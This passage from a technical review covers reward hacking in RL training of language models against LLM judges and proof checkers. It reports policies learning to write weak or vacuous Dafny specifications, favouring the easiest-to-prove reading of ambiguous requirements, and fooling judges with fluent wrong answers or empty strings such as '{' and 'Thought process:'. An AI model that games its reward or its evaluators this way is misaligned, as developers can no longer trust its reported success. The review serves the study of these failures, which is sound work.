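If only 30% of the candidates are faithful, 39% of the approvals are wrong, even though the judge's error rates are unchanged. A small model at the start of training, or any model on hard problems, could easily produce so few faithful candidates. The calculation assumes a constant false-positive rate. If that rate rises during training, a larger share of the approvals will be wrong.

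If the reward requires both a proof and the judge's approval, these rates imply that an unfaithful specification that the policy can always prove earns a higher expected reward than a faithful one that it can prove less than 28% of the time (0.257 / 0.923). This threshold is rough because the 25.7% was measured on unintentional mistakes. The judge might reject deliberately trivial specifications more often, but training would favour whichever weak specifications the judge accepts most often.

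### Rewarding proofs: Re:Form

If tests catch what a judge misses, a developer could drop the judge and base the reward on tests or proofs. Two projects have done this for a related task, in which the policy adds a specification to a finished Dafny program. Since the policy can't change the program, the verifier rules out any specification that the program violates, but it doesn't rule out weak ones.

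*Re:Form*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, rewarded a policy only for writing specifications that compiled and that the Dafny verifier could prove. The share that Dafny verified rose, while the share at least as strong as the reference specification kept falling. The policy had learned to leave out clauses it couldn't prove and to write trivial ones.

Models also write empty specifications without this pressure. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted. Six language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools that don't use language models produced the rest. Of the total, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the output was the program without any annotation, so the verifier had no specification to check.

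To stop the decline, the *Re:Form* team added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove two statements:

1. If an input meets the reference precondition, it also meets the generated one.
2. If an input meets the reference precondition and the output meets the generated postcondition, the output also meets the reference postcondition.

The first statement fails if a specification excludes difficult inputs, and the second fails if it allows a wrong output. If the reference for sorting requires an ordered result with the same multiset as the input, the second statement fails for the four-clause contract, because [1, 2, 2] meets the contract but not the reference. No one has to think of that counterexample in advance. The solver won't prove a false implication, but it will sometimes fail to prove a true one, and a good specification then goes unrewarded.

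With this extra reward, quality stopped declining, though the share that Dafny verified fell slightly. On DafnyComp, a benchmark of programs that combine several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a verifiable specification in 14.0% of single attempts, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. These percentages measure successful verification, so they don't show how many of the specifications were strong.

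The reward also depends entirely on the reference specifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these for most of the roughly 20,000 training programs. Dafny checked them against the code, and people only spot-checked the results. The references can therefore have the same weakness that the reward is meant to prevent.

### Rewarding tests: SpecRL

*SpecRL* replaces the reference specification with wrong outputs. A language model proposes inputs for the program, and the pipeline runs the program to get the outputs. The language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. For a program that finds the largest element of a list, or returns −1 if the list is empty, the tests include:

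| Input | Program's output | Wrong output to reject |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14, the sum |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 |

A specification earns 0.05 if the pipeline can extract it from the model's answer, 0.15 more if it compiles, and 0.30 more if Dafny verifies it. The remaining 0.50 is multiplied by the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. A specification that only requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every element rejects the wrong output 3 but accepts the other three, so it earns 0.625. Allowing empty lists and also requiring the result to be an element of the list whenever the list is non-empty raises the reward to 0.875. A specification that also defines the result for the empty list earns 1.

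Partial credit can encourage bad answers, as Wang and colleagues found with their staged reward. Here, a vacuous specification such as `ensures true` or `requires false` verifies easily and would earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiles but doesn't verify earns 0.2. The researchers therefore give zero to vacuous specifications and to any answer that changes the program or contains an `assume` statement.

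The paper compares this reward with its own version of the *Re:Form* reward, using the same starting models. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 DafnyComp programs, with one attempt each:

| Training | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward for matching the reference | 17.6% | 3.0% |
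| Reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 24.3% | 5.9% |

The *SpecRL* reward did better even on the criterion that the other reward is based on. The share of specifications that Dafny verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness, but these are relative gains with eight attempts per program, equal to 5.6 and 5.7 percentage points.

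Most of the rejected wrong outputs must have come from specifications that Dafny didn't verify, because the verified ones could account for at most 10.4 of the 24.3 points. An unverified specification may reject a wrong output because it is too strong, and it may reject the right output too. When the researchers removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but Dafny verified fewer specifications than before training. The test suite contains only outputs that should be rejected, so without the verifier a model would score best by writing specifications that reject everything.

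A reference specification can itself be too weak, as it is for `findItem`, a function that should return true if a list contains an item with a given name. The reference requires such an item to exist when the result is true, but it places no condition on a false result, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. The reference rejects only two of the eight wrong outputs in the test suite. The policy trained to match the reference added a condition for the first item in the list, and its specification rejected five. That specification already earned full reward for exceeding the reference, so the policy had no incentive to write a stronger one. The *SpecRL* policy wrote a complete specification, which rejected all eight.

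### What tests and references miss

A test suite can only reveal a fault if it contains an output that the faulty specification wrongly accepts. For the four-clause sorting contract, that means an input with repeated elements and a wrong output that changes the number of copies, such as [1, 5, 5] for [1, 1, 5]. Changing one element to a nearby number would instead produce something like [1, 2, 5], which the contract correctly rejects because 2 isn't in the input. If all the wrong outputs are made this way, the contract gets a perfect score.

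The choice of wrong outputs also changes the scores of weaker contracts. Like Agarwal and colleagues, Misu and colleagues measure preconditions and postconditions separately, and they create wrong outputs with small automatic changes. For a whole number, these include adding or subtracting 1 or 2, and replacing the number with 0. If the correct maximum is 5, the contract that only requires a result at least as large as every element rejects 4, 3 and 0 but accepts 6 and 7, so it scores 60%. The same contract scored 25% on the four *SpecRL* tests. A reward based on either score would rank this contract below a complete one, but neither score measures how unfaithful the contract is.

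Human ratings and test scores can also differ on which specifications are good enough. Misu and colleagues had two doctoral students rate 100 verified Java specifications without seeing any scores, then resolve their differences. The team's combined test measure, which requires a postcondition to accept at least 75% of correct outputs and reject at least 75% of wrong ones, matched the students' verdict on only 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions. Executable tests are therefore not a definitive check, even though they are mechanical and each failure is solid evidence of a fault.

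More tests help up to a point. Suppose a weak specification wrongly accepts 3 of the 55 wrong outputs for a problem. A random sample of ten includes at least one of those three 46% of the time. Because many faulty specifications fail far more tests than this, Agarwal and colleagues found that the first few dozen tests caught most of the faults that their full suite caught. This finding doesn't show how many faults the full suite misses.

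Each method also requires something that a user with only a plain description doesn't have:

| Reward or measure | What it needs for each problem | When it catches the four-clause sorting contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Agarwal and colleagues | correct and wrong outputs, valid and invalid inputs, a specification that can run | if some wrong output changes the number of copies |
| *SpecRL* | a correct program, generated wrong outputs, a specification that can run | if some wrong output changes the number of copies |
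| *Re:Form* | a reference specification | always, if the reference counts copies |
| Spec-Harness | a correct program and inputs for it | if some wrong output changes the number of copies |

A developer needs these materials only for the training problems. The trained policy could write specifications for new requirements without them, so the approach is practical wherever enough reference material exists. Codeforces has unusually good material because thousands of contestants have tried to break each other's programs. A pipeline can lose much of its data even when it starts with working programs. *SpecRL* could build test suites for only 4,663 of the 15,906 programs in its largest dataset, mostly because it couldn't isolate a suitable method to test.

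Tests built from a program also compare the specification with that program, not with the requirement. If the program has a bug, *SpecRL* rewards a specification that describes the bug. The same problem arises when the requirement leaves a choice open, because whoever writes the program then decides what the requirement means. A request to "return the largest element" doesn't mention empty lists, but the program in the example returns −1 for them. A specification that leaves this case open could be faithful to the request, yet it would lose marks for accepting 99 as the result for an empty list.

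## Ambiguous requirements and the reading that is easiest to prove

When a requirement has more than one reasonable reading, a specification can differ from what the user meant without contradicting anything the user wrote. For example, if the requirement is "return the second largest element", the answer for [5, 5, 3] is 5 if repeated elements count separately and 3 if each value counts once. A specification can also require all elements of the input to be different, which excludes [5, 5, 3] and lets the program return anything for it.

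*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from error. It calls a requirement ambiguous if experts would find several specifications with different meanings plausible, and a specification erroneous if no expert would find it plausible.

A requirement can be ambiguous and also be formalized incorrectly. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a Dafny specification that GPT-4 had written for the task of finding the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. An empty list therefore satisfies it even when the lists share elements, which is an error under any reading of the task. The task is also ambiguous, because the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] could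 contain 2 once or twice.

An ambiguous requirement doesn't determine which input-output pairs it allows. A judge that has only the text therefore has no good reason to reject a specification that matches one of the reasonable readings, and making the judge more accurate wouldn't change this.

### Three readings and their rewards

Suppose the user wants each value to count once. The chances in this table are invented, and the reward requires both a proof and the judge's approval:

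| Reading | Result for [5, 5, 3] | Chance of proof | Chance of approval | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated elements count separately | 5 | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Each value counts once | 3 | 25% | 80% | 0.20 |
| The input has no repeated elements | anything | 60% | 55% | 0.33 |

The judge is most likely to approve the reading that the user meant, but that reading earns the lowest expected reward. Training would favour the contract that rules out repeats. If the judge approved that contract less than 40% of the time, training would favour the reading that gives 5, which is also not what the user meant. If the judge approved all three readings every time, each reading's expected reward would equal its chance of being proved, and the contract that rules out repeats would lead by a larger margin.

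A small advantage grows over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the three readings start out equally common, and after each round the model produces them in the same proportions as in its successes from that round. After five rounds, 78% of its specifications would rule out repeats and 6% would express what the user meant.

### Why an extra precondition is hard to catch

Here is a contract for the reading without repeats:

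```
method SecondLargest(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| >= 2
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] != s[j]
  ensures r in s
  ensures exists m :: m in s && m > r &&
            forall x :: x in s ==> x == m || x <= r
```

The postcondition requires the result to be in the list, with exactly one larger value *m*. This is also the right postcondition for the user's reading. To get the contract that the user wanted, we only have to replace the second `requires` clause:

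```
  requires exists x, y :: x in s && y in s && x != y
```

The user's reading needs this precondition because a list like [5, 5] has no second largest value. A judge therefore can't treat a precondition as suspicious just because the requirement doesn't mention it. It has to decide which unstated assumptions are reasonable. For example, "all elements differ" is reasonable for a list of customer numbers but not for exam marks.

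Assuming that the list has no repeats makes the contract easier to meet. A program that sorts the list from largest to smallest and returns the second element meets this contract, but it fails the user's contract because it returns 5 for [5, 5, 3]. Any program that meets either of the other two contracts also meets the one that assumes no repeats. Bursuc and colleagues note that preconditions help verification by supplying assumptions, while postconditions add work. Leaving out a guarantee about the input, as models did on some Codeforces problems, makes a proof harder.

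Mechanical checks can miss the extra precondition too. The contract isn't vacuous, and no program that returns a constant can meet it, so an exploit search would find nothing. A test on a list with repeated elements would reveal the problem, but only if the test writer had already decided that such lists are valid inputs.

The proof gives the user little protection in the excluded cases. Dafny checks that calls from verified code meet the precondition, but unverified code can still call the compiled method with [5, 5, 3] and get a wrong answer, even though the method's proof is valid.

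### How often requirements are ambiguous

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. In Lahiri's 2024 experiment, the human label and the tests both counted a specification that took the first reading as wrong, although many programmers would have read the request the same way. A gold check on an ambiguous requirement therefore also depends on which reading somebody chose.

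Neither work reports how often requirements are ambiguous. In the 2024 experiment, Lahiri's tool could check 64 of 153 Dafny specifications against examples. It found at least three that people had labelled strong but were too weak, including the one for shared elements. Another, for the largest difference between two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. These are errors, since no reading of the task allows a number larger than the maximum.

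The weak and poorly translated specifications that Bursuc and colleagues found in their hand review don't measure ambiguity either. For example, some of the faulty Verus specifications differed from their Dafny originals, which specified arithmetic on very large numbers. The Dafny text has only one meaning, so a translation that changes it is a mistake.

Other studies come closer to measuring ambiguity, mostly in requirements for safety-critical systems. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model formalize each of 64 hemodialysis requirements five times and used a solver to check whether the five versions were equivalent. For 12 of the requirements (19%), they were not. With so few requirements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 30%. The method also counts some errors as ambiguity, and it misses an ambiguous requirement if the model chooses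 the same reading all five times.

Mendoza and colleagues asked three experts to list as many reasonable interpretations of each requirement as they could. The lists ranged from 1 to 64 specifications per requirement across 121 requirements for a medical ventilator, 1 to 10 across 46 robotics requirements, and 1 to 20 across 15 aviation requirements. An ordinary sentence can therefore have dozens of defensible formal versions, though these ranges don't show how many a typical sentence has.

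Dataset builders can also leave out ambiguous requirements. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed up to 48.43% of the entries in existing datasets of temporal-logic specifications for four reasons, only one of which was ambiguity about timing. The paper also proposes choosing the strict reading of a requirement that contains the word "first", because a loose reading can ignore the word and the writer presumably included it for a purpose. A judge could apply a rule like this without asking anyone, but it wouldn't help with "second largest element", where no extra word favours either reading.

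### Asking the user about an example

A user who can't read Dafny can still say what the program should return for [5, 5, 3]. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that presents users with questions of this kind. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder favours tests on which the programs disagree. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards programs that conflict with the answer.

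For the second largest element, TiCoder could choose among the three readings by asking only whether the result for [5, 5, 3] should be 5. "Yes" selects the reading in which repeated elements count separately, and "no" rules it out. "Undefined" means the user doesn't need an answer for this input, so the extra precondition is acceptable.

Lahiri's 2026 article reports a study in which 15 professional developers evaluated model-written code. They judged it correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and tested whether people could judge programs, not full formal specifications. Still, the improvement is large enough to suggest that examples help people notice a wrong reading.

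nl2spec asks for a different kind of correction. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, built a tool that translates a sentence into temporal logic and shows which phrase produced which part of the formula. The user can edit these pairs. One expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", meaning that b must hold either immediately or one step later. The tool's formula required b to hold exactly two steps later. Correcting the formula for the phrase about b was enough to fix the whole translation.

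Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate, and at least nine were ambiguous. The tool translated 16 as the experts intended on the first attempt, and 31 in total after up to three rounds of corrections per sentence. The researchers made the corrections themselves and could compare the output with the experts' formulas, so the result shows that the right corrections can be made through the interface, but not that a user would notice when one is needed.

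ARTEMIS, a tool by Mendoza and colleagues, shows the user a trace, which is a short sequence of system states, and asks whether the requirement allows it. One aviation requirement says that exceeding a sensor limit shall "latch an autopilot pullup". The pullup could start immediately, at the next step or at some later time, among other possibilities. ARTEMIS divides the requirement into parts so that each trace involves few variables, then looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidate readings allow. If every answer eliminates half, narrowing *n* candidates to one takes about log₂ *n* questions, or about ten for 1,000 candidates. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares candidates in pairs and can take *n* − 1 questions.

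In Mendoza and colleagues' tests, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average reduction across all requirements was smaller, a factor of 1.74. A program rather than a person answered the questions, accepting or rejecting each trace according to a specification that an expert had already written. The experiment therefore measures how many questions a user would face, but not how often the user would answer wrongly.

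Choosing between candidates also works only if one of them is right. For 14% of the requirements, the model produced no plausible specification in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers added the experts' versions to the candidates for the comparison.

### Why a training loop can't easily ask

During training, there is usually no user to ask about an ambiguous requirement, because the requirements come from a dataset whose writers aren't available. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained their formalizer on 2,048 problems with 16 answers each, which makes 32,768 answers, more than anyone would want to answer questions about.

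A developer could instead settle the readings before training, with a few questions per problem. At the 11-question maximum for ARTEMIS, 2,048 problems would need 22,528 answers, which is a lot of work but possible for a well-funded project. Adding the answers to the requirements would give the judge grounds for rejecting the wrong readings. But the questions would cover only the readings that appeared among the candidates at the time. During training, the policy could find another convenient assumption that nobody had asked about, such as a limit on the length of the list.

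Mendoza and colleagues replaced the user with a program, which requires a correct specification for every problem. The policy's specification can then be compared directly with the correct one, so there is no need for questions. A language model that replaces the user has the same ambiguous text as the judge. It still has to guess which reading the user meant, and the policy can learn which guesses the model tends to make.

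Training can also hide the ambiguity from methods that look for disagreement among samples. In the illustration above, the three readings are equally common at first, so five samples would all agree only about 1% of the time. After ten rounds, 95% of the specifications would rule out repeats, and five samples would all agree 79% of the time. A tool that compared them would usually find nothing to ask about, though the requirement would be just as ambiguous. Sampling from a separate model that isn't being trained would reduce this risk.

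The extra precondition has a simpler partial remedy. Before training, the developer can decide which inputs are valid and have the pipeline reject any specification that excludes one of them. This would stop the policy from excluding [5, 5, 3], but it wouldn't settle whether the answer is 5 or 3.

None of these studies reports a policy learning during training to choose the readings that are easiest to prove. The argument that a policy would learn this rests on the reward arithmetic and on evidence that requirements often allow several specifications. A developer could test this argument by giving a policy deliberately ambiguous requirements before and after training and counting how often it chooses each reading. If the easier reading became more common even where users had said they meant the harder one, the reward would be the likely cause.

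## Two controlled studies of policies trained against a judge

Two papers from 2026 tracked how many of a policy's answers were correct as it trained against a judge. This showed how the training affected the judge's error rate, which none of the work on specifications described so far has measured. Both papers used mathematics problems, not formal specifications, and none of the policies had more than 1.5 billion parameters. The gold check was a program, hidden from the policy, that compared each final number with the known answer.

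### Acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before this training, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang paired these models with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, making 12 policy-judge pairs, and trained each pair two to four times.

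The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. A faithfulness judge similarly has no correct specification to compare with. Wang's judges also had to answer Yes or No without first working through the problem. The reward was a number between 0 and 1 that measured how strongly the judge leaned towards Yes. To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each pair before training, at the score that 80% of the policy's correct answers reached.

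The table gives the results for the smaller policy and each judge's AUC before training. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | AUC | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 | Answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.47 |
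| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.27 → 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.45 → 0.91 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 |

Before the policy's training, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the held-out answers. At most 33% of the held-out answers can have been both accepted and correct, so at least 42% of the judge's acceptances were mistakes. After 150 training steps, it accepted 91%, and at most 25% can have been both accepted and correct, so at least 73% of its acceptances were mistakes. Although the judge did not change, its false-positive rate rose from 27% to 86% because the policy learned to write different wrong answers.

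Across all 12 pairs, the false-positive rate late in training was between 0.47 and 0.99. Accuracy, averaged over the repeated runs, never rose more than 0.04 above its starting level. With 200 test problems, an improvement of that size could be due to chance, though a small real improvement is also possible.

To test whether the recipe was too weak to teach these models anything, Wang ran it with the gold check as the reward. After 150 steps, the larger policy solved 5.4 percentage points more of 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The recipe could therefore improve this policy, so the judges' rewards are probably why it didn't improve in the main experiment. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, but the interval includes zero (−1.5 to 5.9), so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges. The judges probably did cause its losses, because with the gold reward it still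 solved 32% of the usual 200 problems at step 150, compared with 9% under the 1.5B Qwen judge and 2% under the 1B OLMo judge.

A developer who measured accuracy only on the answers sampled during training could easily have missed all this, because that accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. The models picked each word partly at random during training but always took the most likely word in the held-out test. Training reduced the randomness, so the sampled answers came to resemble those the model would already have given in the test. After 50 steps under the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 23 points, while its test accuracy had risen by 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Sampled accuracy also rose more than test accuracy early in training with the gold reward, so this gap isn't a sign of judge hacking, though it can hide such hacking.

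### One wrong sum in a fluent answer

In one GSM8K problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The question is how many they drew altogether. After 57 steps of training against the 7B Qwen judge, the larger policy wrote a clear explanation with these calculations:

```
Peter:    5 + 3 = 8
Quincy:   8 + 20 = 28
Total:    5 + 8 + 28 = 31
```

The total should be 41. The judge gave the answer a score of 0.82, well into the range it accepted.

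Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like this. Wang and a language model read 220 of them. In 127, the first error was a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step; in 54, it was an arithmetic mistake; and in 28, it was a misread number or relation. The rest were mostly answers that the gold check had misread or that fitted the problem but not the official solution. The answers didn't contain strange symbols, messages to the judge or padding, and for most judges the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

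The policy already wrote such answers before training, and the judge accepted some of them, so training didn't have to produce a new kind of answer. In one example, the untrained policy wrote two wrong solutions to the same problem, and the 3B Qwen judge rejected one and accepted the other. Rewards then made the convincing wrong answers more common. A policy can also write a mostly correct but unfaithful specification by accident, with several true clauses and one missing.

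### How much a better judge helps

To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of the remaining room each policy had used up:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start).

For the smaller policy and the 3B Qwen judge, this is (0.86 − 0.27) / 0.73, or about 0.81. Over the 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also did better.

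However, AUC is only a rough guide to how easily a policy can fool a judge. The 3B Qwen, 8B Llama and 7B OLMo judges had nearly the same AUC, but their fooled fractions for the smaller policy were 0.82, 0.67 and 0.85. Even the best judge in the study accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% after. The false-positive rate a developer measures before training can therefore be far lower than the rate after it.

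Wang also asked whether a judge's resistance to being fooled depends on its own ability or on its lead over the policy. One comparison favoured the judge's own ability. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one, so if the lead were what mattered, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. But the 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of one half after about 26 steps, and the 7B judge after about 90. However, 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges of strong policies.

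An attempt to predict the outcome was also inconclusive. Wang chose a predictor using earlier runs, then tested it unchanged on three new judges. The predictor ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly. Plain AUC ordered all three correctly, but a random predictor would do so one time in six.

The fooled fraction reached one half within 19 to 46 steps, or about 1,200 to 2,900 sampled answers, for every judge except the 7B Qwen judge. FormaRL sampled several times as many answers during training, so its training may have been long enough for judge hacking, even though few of its early answers compiled.

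A second judge would have caught many of the hacks but not all. Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B wrong answers that the 3B and 7B Qwen judges had accepted during training, and these fooled Llama between 7% and 36% of the time. Answers that had worked on the weakest Qwen judge fooled Llama at most 5% of the time. The gold check had misread some correct answers from the 7B runs as wrong, so the higher figures are slightly inflated. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the numbers and reading all the answer samples.

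### Exposure: how often a mistake earns a reward

Wang's study shows that a policy will find a judge's weaknesses but not which weakness it will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict this. A policy can only learn a pattern that it sometimes writes and that the judge sometimes accepts. If a training step samples *N* answers, then

exposure = *N* × (how often the policy writes the pattern) × (the judge's false-positive rate on it).

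This is the number of rewards per step that the pattern can be expected to earn at the start of training.

Their judges did see the reference answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. The team studied 14 families of empty answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Suppose a policy writes "{" in 2.46% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.66%, and the judge accepts them on 69% and 86% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

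256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 for "{", and 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 for "Thought process:".

These figures are from one of the actual runs. The judge was more easily fooled by "Thought process:", but the policy learned to write "{" first.

Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, belonged to any of the 14 families. To make the patterns more common, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The team rotated these percentages over three versions of the model so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. This let them change how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

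The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Three of them were controls without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that contained it and fooled the judge had risen, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12. It was the one with the highest false-positive rate in only six. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited was neither the one that the judge accepted most often nor the one that the policy wrote most often.

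Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it. This would be expected if a pattern had to be rewarded a fairly fixed number of times before it took over, though the actual number of rewards ranged from 234 to 804.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies could exploit it. One judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and another was a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the policy's normal answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

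A judge's false-positive rate on each pattern was a good predictor of whether a policy would exploit that pattern at all. It scored 0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while exposure scored 0.974. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which pattern a policy exploits first. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they aren't 12 independent tests.

### Blocking a pattern, and planting fewer

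In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule that always rejected it, and recorded their prediction before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would dominate in three of the runs, while the false-positive rate alone did so in none. Blocking the pattern that had dominated the original run delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern replaced it, so fixing one weakness at a time may help little.

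The pattern that the team wrongly expected to win had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge initially accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, including good ones. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, and the pattern was barely above that average, so GRPO would reinforce it only weakly.

In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect in real data. Six more runs used only two patterns, with a combined share of 3% to 3.8%. The researchers chose the patterns so that predictions based on exposure would differ either from those based on the false-positive rate or from those based on how often the policy wrote the patterns. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs, and each takeover fell within the range of steps the researchers had predicted.

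But exposure at the start didn't predict the final result. In three of the four runs where the pattern that lost at first had the higher false-positive rate, it replaced the early winner by step 300. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy exploited "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average reward was close to the reward for "{", so an answer that the judge accepted more often could still become more common.

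### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran the same experiments on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all among the 21 with planted patterns and hard problems. It occurred in none of the 12 runs with easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

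The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests why. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group, the average reward is *q* and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). An accepted answer then has an advantage of

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q).

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
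| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.6 | −1.7 |

An empty answer has an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only answer the judge accepts, and about 0.6 if the judge also accepts five good answers. Each rejection also penalizes a pattern more on easy problems than on hard ones.

In the actual runs, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the early answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. The typical advantage of an accepted answer was therefore 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two problem sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

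### Empty answers without planting

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already seen a policy find one of these patterns without planted examples. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had the reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and by the end 94% of them consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's answers.

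The team then tried ten such strings on other judges. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of GSM8K problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space 57.7% of the time. Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, which accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, however, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

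When the 72B judge saw only the answer and the reference, without the problem, its average false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the policy's answer. A faithfulness judge's prompt can't leave out the requirement in the same way, because the requirement is one of the two texts the judge has to compare.

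Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help, and it raised the 7B Qwen judge's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Training judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers worked much better and cut a 7B judge's average rate across all the tests to 0.1%. That training teaches a judge to reject answers with no content, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a complete answer that has one arithmetic error.

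Most formal pipelines already block empty answers such as "{", because they don't compile as a Dafny contract or a Lean theorem. A policy in such a pipeline has to fool the judge with something that at least looks like a specification, so the fluent mistakes in Wang's study are the closer comparison.

### Judges that reason before they answer

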